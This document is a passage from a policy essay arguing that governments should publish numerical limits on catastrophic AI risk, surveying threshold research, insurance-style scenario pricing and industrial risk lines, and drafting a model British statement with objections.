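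There is also some evidence against the claim that attention to catastrophic risk distracts from immediate harms. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, in which people read headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophic risk made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Parliaments may still face a trade-off because legislators have little time, but a limit on catastrophic risk would leave existing discrimination laws in force.

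Those who doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk should also have little to fear from a limit. A minister who believes the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 1 in a billion could promise to act if independent assessors ever put it above 1 in a million. If the minister is right, the promise would cost little more than the assessors' salaries.

### Which reasons rule out a limit in words

A government that won't state a number can still set a limit, for example by banning a specific AI capability. The six reasons apply quite differently to numerical and non-numerical limits.

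| Reason for silence | Against a number | Against a limit in words |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can estimate the probability | Makes a binding number hard to enforce | Little force, since testers can check for a named ability |
| It becomes a licence | Real, unless developers must keep reducing risk | Worse if the words are vague |
| It puts a price on death | Strong politically | Weaker, since a ban names no acceptable death toll |
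| Lawsuits and tied hands | Depends on how binding it is | The same |
| Technology moves too fast | Weak, though estimates need updating | Stronger, because new abilities make a list outdated |
| Too speculative | Strongest for extinction | The same |

Developers defend not publishing risk limits mainly by saying that risk is hard to estimate, but this difficulty gives governments almost no reason to avoid stating a limit in words. American officials emphasise the speed of the technology, which is a stronger argument against lists of banned abilities than against a number. Only the worries about rivals, lawsuits and speculation apply to both worded and numerical limits, and a government can address most of them by making its limit conditional or non-binding.

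### What silence costs

When a government states no limit, developers decide which models are safe enough to release. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers also use their thresholds differently. Some stop a release when a model reaches the threshold, while others add more safeguards, which makes the thresholds hard for outsiders to compare.

Without a common standard, similar dangers get different treatment, and people can die as a result even when everyone means well. Tammy Tengs and John Graham studied 185 American life-saving measures in 1996 and found that the country spent heavily on some that saved few people while neglecting cheap ones that would have saved many. They calculated that the same money, about $21 billion a year, could have saved some 60,000 more lives annually. The same thing could easily happen in AI policy. Officials might hold back one model over a 1-in-10,000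 risk and approve another with a 1-in-100 risk because its developer had better relations with the White House, without anyone outside knowing.

Officials will probably have to make more such decisions soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Without an agreed limit, officials will have to work out how much risk to accept each time, possibly during an emergency.

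Without a stated number, voters also can't judge how much risk their government has chosen to accept. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which about 8 in 10 American adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Two-thirds disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but few thought that either party had an advantage on the issue. This is unsurprising when neither party has stated a limit. Two candidates can both promise to keep AI under human control even if one would accept a 1-in-100 yearly chance of catastrophe and the other only 1 in a million.

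## What a defensible public statement would contain

To state a limit, a government would have to settle who chooses the figure, how testers check a model against it, and what happens when experts disagree. Researchers have published proposals on all three and mostly agree that governments should set the limit. They differ over what to do until one exists and how much weight to give a probability that nobody can measure well.

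### Who should choose the number

In nuclear power, aviation, food and medicine, governments usually define the acceptable level of risk, and companies must show that their products meet it. Behrens and Özcan compared the four industries in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* and found that countries don't need to agree on one figure. France limits the chance of serious reactor failure to 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, while the American figure is 1 in 10,000. They also found that limits often come late. The United States introduced its first safety rules for federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed.

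Koessler and colleagues say regulators have the most legitimacy to set a risk threshold for AI. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) agree in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. They think that until a regulator sets one, each developer should publish its own risk tolerance, consult the public about it, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, are much less comfortable with developers setting acceptable risk levels when governments don't. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should only measure risk, leaving elected representatives and regulators to decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over that decision,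 and that talk of an arms race and of speculative existential risks has skewed the decisions they make.

An interim figure from a developer would still be useful because legislators could reject it, unlike the word "severe". But it could be hard to tighten later, since a company that had spent two years building its safeguards around 1 in 1,000 would lobby hard against 1 in 100,000.

In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 379 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements about thresholds, and 166 took part (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). Respondents generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that governments should be able to enforce them. Most also wanted companies to disclose publicly when a model exceeds a threshold. They did not agree on what else a company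 should do then, or on how to justify a particular threshold. One statement proposed that thresholds should be quantitative, but the paper does not list this among the qualities that respondents generally agreed on.

The survey never directly asked whether thresholds were a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this may have implied they were.

### From a tolerance to a test

Engineers need more than a probability of catastrophe to decide what to do. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that developers choose a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Risk estimates could play a more direct part as they become more reliable.

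Campos and colleagues also account for safeguards by translating a risk tolerance into pairs of measurements. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous the model is, for example by its score on a set of laboratory tasks. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, for example by the share of dangerous requests that a filter stops. For a given tolerance, each level of danger requires a minimum level of control.

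Suppose 1,000 people a year try to get a model's help with a pathogen, as in the earlier example, and the tolerated chance of an epidemic is 1 in 100,000 per year.

| People who start an epidemic, among those the model helps | Share of attempts the filter must stop |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.999% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99% |

No one could derive the right-hand column from a capability threshold alone. If the government loosened its tolerance to 1 in 1,000, the filter in the first row would need to stop only 99.9% of attempts. A developer that couldn't reach the required figure would have to pause development until it could. Campos and colleagues think developers can do most of the preparation before the final training run, so that the system causes little delay.

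The weak point is the model of how the harm happens. Nobody knows whether 1,000 people a year would try, or how many would succeed. Campos and colleagues suggest questioning experts over several rounds and tying the questions to tests. For example, experts could judge which hacking tasks a model would need to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. A model's score on those tasks could then be used to estimate real-world risk, though the estimate would still rest on expert judgement.

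For the short term, they accept a tolerance that describes the harm in words but still gives a probability. Their example sets a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. They offer the figure to illustrate the format, not as a recommendation. It would be a poor limit because a 10% yearly chance becomes a 65% chance over ten years, and "damage" could mean a broken traffic light or a month without electricity.

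In the long term, they would express tolerance as probability multiplied by severity. This measure is simple, but it treats a likely small accident and a very unlikely human extinction as equivalent if the expected number of deaths is the same.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting that Oxford University's AI governance researchers convened, proposes sorting AI systems into tiers with names like "acceptable" and "dangerous" and setting the safeguards for each tier in advance. In its illustration, society might accept an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one, but reject a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second.

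They also have a plan for risks that are hard to quantify. Assessors should use probabilities where they can, as in cybersecurity, where there are records of past incidents and small AI attacks will probably come before large ones. Where the margin of error is too wide, assessors should write representative scenarios and define tiers by how much of a scenario has come true. They should base tiers on capabilities alone only as a last resort. Loss of control is hard to place because its possible outcomes vary so much in severity.

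*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) aims for "good, not perfect" thresholds. It grew out of two workshops with companies, civil society and government, and covers eight kinds of risk, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and economic disruption. A statement about catastrophe should probably leave discrimination to other laws, because a count of deaths would miss most of the harm. But the advice to begin with imperfect thresholds is sound, because a government can revise a threshold that tests show to be bad, and developers will decide what risk is acceptable while it waits for a perfect one.

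### Pricing disasters that have not happened

To produce the estimates, Carpenter wants the US government to borrow a method from terrorism insurance. Every year, the Treasury writes a detailed attack scenario and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Only the smallest insurers may decline to answer, and at least 90% of the relevant companies respond. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government $4–7 million a year to run.

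These exercises estimate how large the losses would be if an attack happened, but not how likely the attack is. In one, the estimated losses from an attack on nuclear power plants were more than $240 billion. An AI version would therefore supply the second part of the five-part test but not the third.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) go further in *Dark Speculation* by also asking underwriters for probabilities. One group imagines disasters in detail, another prices them, and decision-makers combine the results. They recommend keeping the two groups independent, which seems wise because someone who has spent a month writing about a disaster may start to find it too plausible.

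The combined figure is a sum. Suppose underwriters price three invented scenarios:

| Scenario | Yearly chance | Loss if it happens | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a payment network | 1 in 100 | $50 billion | $500 million |
| Week-long national blackout | 1 in 1,000 | $1 trillion | $1 billion |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | $20 trillion | $2 billion |

The rarest event accounts for more than half of the $3.5 billion total, so an error in its probability matters most. The total is also a minimum, because it leaves out disasters that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues regard such omissions as the central problem with AI risk, and they propose to keep imagining new scenarios and adding them to the table.

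Insurers' methods could inform a limit on the risk of thousands of deaths, but not on the risk of extinction. Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure AI developers against disasters and charge each one according to its risk, which would give developers a reason to be careful. But Trout points out that governments are "judgment-proof" against existential risks, meaning that nobody could make them pay afterwards.

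### How far the industrial limits stretch

A government looking for a figure might start with the limits chemical plants already meet. This table extends the British limit for one site (50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year) along its slope of −1, and the Dutch guide line along its slope of −2.

| Deaths (N or more) | British line, per year | Dutch line, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
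| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

The universe is about 14 billion years old, so even the more lenient line would permit human extinction less than once in 50 times the age of the universe. These bottom-row figures should not be read as British or Dutch policy, because officials drew the lines for accidents at hazardous sites. Three things change when the lines are applied to AI instead of a chemical plant.

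Britain's limit on the risk of a major industrial accident applies to each site, and a frontier model has no obvious equivalent of a site. One model can run in dozens of data centres at once, or on thousands of private computers if anyone can download it. The unit matters because the limit for one site is much stricter than the equivalent limit for the whole industry would be. Britain had about 1,400 sites holding large quantities of dangerous substances, and if every one carried exactly the permitted risk, the country would have an accident with 50 or more deaths about every three and a half years.

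The British figure also comes from a judgement about one cluster of plants on the Thames. Applying it to 8 billion deaths instead of 50 means extrapolating by a factor of 160 million. A slope of −1 counts every death equally, however many happen together, and gives no weight to the people who would never be born. Someone who cares about future generations would therefore want a steeper line.

A frontier model can endanger people who get little benefit from it and have no vote in the country that permits it, whereas a chemical plant endangers neighbours who live under the same government and may work there.

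Even if a government adopted the extended line, nobody could show that a model met it. After n years without an accident, an assessor can be 95% confident only that the yearly chance of one is below about 3 in n. Showing that the chance is below 1 in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 accident-free years, and showing that it is below 1 in 800 billion would take about 2.4 trillion.

Nuclear engineers avoid the wait by testing parts separately and multiplying the results. But the calculation may itself contain a mistake, as Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010 in a paper about particle colliders. The true risk is then

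(chance the reasoning is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

Suppose assessors calculate a 1-in-800-billion yearly chance of extinction, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that they have overlooked something important, in which case the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000. The possible oversight alone contributes a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million, which is 80,000 times the calculated figure, so almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the assessors are wrong.

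### Dividing a limit among developers

A limit on the total risk to society doesn't require a definition of a site, but someone has to divide it among companies. Caputo and colleagues observe that people often discuss AI risk one company at a time, while society accepts the combined risk from all of them.

If a government accepts a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a given catastrophe from all frontier AI and divides that risk equally among ten developers, each may account for 1 in 100,000. A developer with five models could allow each of them 1 in 500,000. Dividing the risk this way works because small independent probabilities nearly add up. Ten independent risks of 1 in 100,000 give a total within 0.05% of 1 in 10,000.

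The division is only as good as its assumptions:

- **The ten developers are the only ones.** If three of them are abroad, ignore the limit and each carry a 1-in-10,000 risk, the total rises to about 1 in 2,700, even if the other seven comply perfectly. An eleventh developer would also need a share, so the government should hold some back or shrink the existing ones.
- **Each disaster belongs to one developer.** A terrorist might plan an attack with one company's model and write the software with another's. Each company could honestly report a small risk from its own model when tested alone, although the combination is dangerous. Agents from different companies might also interact in ways that no single developer tests.
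- **Equal shares are fair.** A company with a billion users may do more good than one with a million, and might deserve a larger share. The government could auction shares, as some do with pollution permits, but the richest company could then buy the right to be the most dangerous.

A flaw common to all ten models could make them fail together. This would not raise the chance of at least one failure above the sum of their shares, but it would make the resulting disaster worse, so a model that fits within the limit for 1,000 deaths could break the limit for a million.

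### What people say they would accept

Most surveys about AI catastrophe measure how likely people think it is. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. This doesn't mean that a quarter of voters accept the risk, since some may think nothing can be done about it, or may answer a strange question carelessly.

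An Australian survey came closer to asking about tolerance. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, describes the answers of 933 people to several trade-offs:

| What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|
| AI should be at least as safe as commercial aviation | 94% expect this |
| Delay advanced AI by 10 years to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5% | 80% support |
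| A delay of 50 years | Majority support |
| Accept a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and 20 extra years of life | Half refuse |

The aviation result is the most quotable but the hardest to use, because Noetel gives the risk of death as 1 in 30 million per flight, and AI has no equivalent of a flight. One could instead use the article's figure of about 150 deaths a year from commercial flying. An extinction risk of 1 in 53 million a year would produce the same average number of deaths. Respondents probably had neither number in mind and wanted AI held to the safety standards of the strictest industry they knew.

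The trade-offs are more informative because respondents have to give something up. If "catastrophe" means extinction, cutting the risk by 4.5 percentage points saves 360 million lives on average. A ten-year delay would lose more lives than that only if AI could prevent more than about half of all deaths from the first day. Four in five respondents therefore made a reasonable choice under most assumptions about AI's benefits.

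The public splits about evenly on the survey question about a 1% risk, even though the question presents enormous benefits as certain. A real government could not promise those benefits, so people would probably tolerate less risk from an actual model. A yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 1% over a century. If that limit applied to extinction, roughly half of these respondents might reject it even with the benefits guaranteed.

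The answers also predate the model escapes of 2026. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the survey's technical report to November 2025. The national security practitioners mentioned earlier answered a similar question, and most thought the danger had already reached their limit.

A survey in one country can't settle a limit for the world. People also respond differently to a risk of extinction described as "1%" than to the same risk described as "80 million deaths on average". A government that wanted guidance from the public should ask both ways, state the period the risk covers, and give respondents time to discuss it, as citizens' assemblies do.

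### A model statement

The statement below, including its figures, is an invented example for Britain, where a committee of MPs has asked ministers to define acceptable harms and set risk thresholds.

> In any calendar year, frontier AI from all developers together may add no more than the following to the chance of a single event anywhere in the world, compared with a world without frontier AI: 1 in 10,000 for an event that kills 1,000 or more people, 1 in 10 million for one that kills 1 million or more, and 1 in 10 billion for one that kills 1 billion or more or permanently ends human control over AI. Parliament sets these limits, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) divides them among developers. Each developer's share covers all its models, including those it uses only internally, and the shares together may not exceed the limits. Before a developer trains or releases a new frontier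 model, five teams with no financial ties to any developer estimate its risk. If two or more teams put the risk above the developer's share of any limit, the developer is over the limit. Where the teams cannot make a useful estimate, HSE applies a published list of dangerous abilities, and a developer whose model has any of them is over the limit unless it convinces HSE otherwise. A developer that is over the limit must stop training the model and withdraw it from users in Britain within 24 hours, and HSE publishes its reasons within seven days. A developer that is under the limit must still make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. Parliament reviews the limits by 31 December 2027, and within 60 days of any AI incident that kills 50 or more people.

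If ten developers share the first limit equally, each is allowed a 1-in-100,000 chance, the same as the British line allows one site for 1,000 deaths. The other limits follow the same slope, so the permitted average at the lower edge of every band is one death in ten years. The bands run upwards from a minimum with no gaps between them. A gap can easily appear, as it did when *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the study of 272 experts mentioned earlier, raised its threshold for catastrophic financial harm to $100 billion and left losses of around $50 billion without a category.

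The rule about disagreement matters more than it appears to. Suppose the five teams estimate a developer's chance of causing 1,000 or more deaths at 1 in 1 million, 1 in 500,000, 1 in 200,000, 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 2,000. The developer's share is 1 in 100,000.

| Rule for combining the estimates | Result | Is the developer within its share? |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 200,000 | Yes |
| Geometric mean (the average on a scale of tenfold steps) | 1 in 100,000 | Only just |
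| Second-highest estimate | 1 in 50,000 | No |
| Ordinary mean | About 1 in 9,500 | No |
| Highest estimate | 1 in 2,000 | No |

Five honest teams could therefore lead to either decision, depending on which rule combines their estimates, a detail few voters would notice. The choice of rule matters in real surveys too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the mean estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was more than three times the median. The model statement uses the second-highest estimate, so one team with an unusually high estimate can't block an AI model alone, and a developer can't get approval by finding three teams with low estimates. A government may prefer a different rule, but it has to choose one before seeing the estimates.

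The Forecasting Research Institute panel put the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.3%. Spread over four years, that is about 1 in 1,300 a year, or about 7,500 times the second limit. If the teams agreed with the panel, most work on new frontier models within HSE's reach would have to stop immediately.

A minister who finds this absurd can set a higher number. To permit what the panel expects, the second limit would have to be at least 1 in 1,300, or an average of roughly 600,000 deaths a year, which is close to the toll in Noetel's image of five Dreamliners crashing every day. The minister could instead argue that the panel is wrong, but would then have to say what the right estimate is.

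### Objections to the statement

On one view, no government has the right to accept a risk of extinction on behalf of other people, so the third limit is wrong at any figure above zero. Most of the people exposed to a model that Britain permits never voted for its Parliament, because they live elsewhere or have not been born.

Much of this objection is correct. Parliament can't consent for Brazilians, and a vote in London doesn't make the risk fair to them. But the objection applies even more strongly to a government that permits frontier AI and states no limit, since it imposes a risk on the same people without telling them how large it is. Those who strictly oppose imposing any chance of death on people who haven't agreed to it should call for a worldwide ban, and some do. But that principle would also forbid flying aircraft over houses. Extinction is different because nobody would survive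 to receive compensation or change the policy, which is a good reason to set the limit extremely low. The statement can also acknowledge the lack of consent by giving the most risk that frontier AI "may add", without claiming that anyone has accepted it.

A second objection is that the third limit would have no practical effect, because no team could tell a 1-in-10-billion risk from a 1-in-10-million one. Teams indeed couldn't, which is why clause 4 exists. In practice, the list of dangerous abilities would decide nearly every case in the top band and many in the middle one. The figure would still be a reason for HSE to put the burden of proof on the developer, but HSE couldn't calculate the list from it. Koessler and colleagues face the same difficulty when they use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, and it gets worse as the permitted risk gets smaller.

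Khlaaf and Myers West would probably object to the choice of scale. Starr thought that autocracies and military organisations focus too heavily on risks to society as a whole, while democracies also weigh the risk to each individual. The model statement sets no limit on individual risk, so an AI system could kill 900 people in one town every year without breaching it. The statement should include such a limit, and HSE's existing maximum of 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public is an obvious candidate. It matches the upper bound that Starr proposed for nuclear power.

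They might also distrust the five teams, since the people who estimate AI risk for a living are a small group who read each other's work. If all five make the same mistake, counting votes won't reveal it. HSE could reduce, but not remove, this problem by including underwriters, virologists and power engineers who have no stake in AI.

The most practical objection is that Britain doesn't control most frontier developers, so the same statement would have much more force coming from the US government. HSE could keep an American or Chinese model away from British users, but those users are a small share of the people who could misuse it. Companies that HSE can't reach would then break the limit on the worldwide total, and no wording can fix this. Britain could at least publish the estimated risk from each developer, including foreign ones, and other governments could adopt the same figures or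 explain why theirs are higher.

Finally, the statement counts only deaths and loss of control. An AI-driven financial collapse that ruined millions of people but killed few would be within every limit. A government could add a parallel scale in money, starting at the $100 billion used in the study of 272 experts. American agencies' value for preventing a death makes $100 billion worth about ten times as much as 1,000 lives, but few voters would treat the two as interchangeable, so the money scale would need its own set of accepted probabilities.
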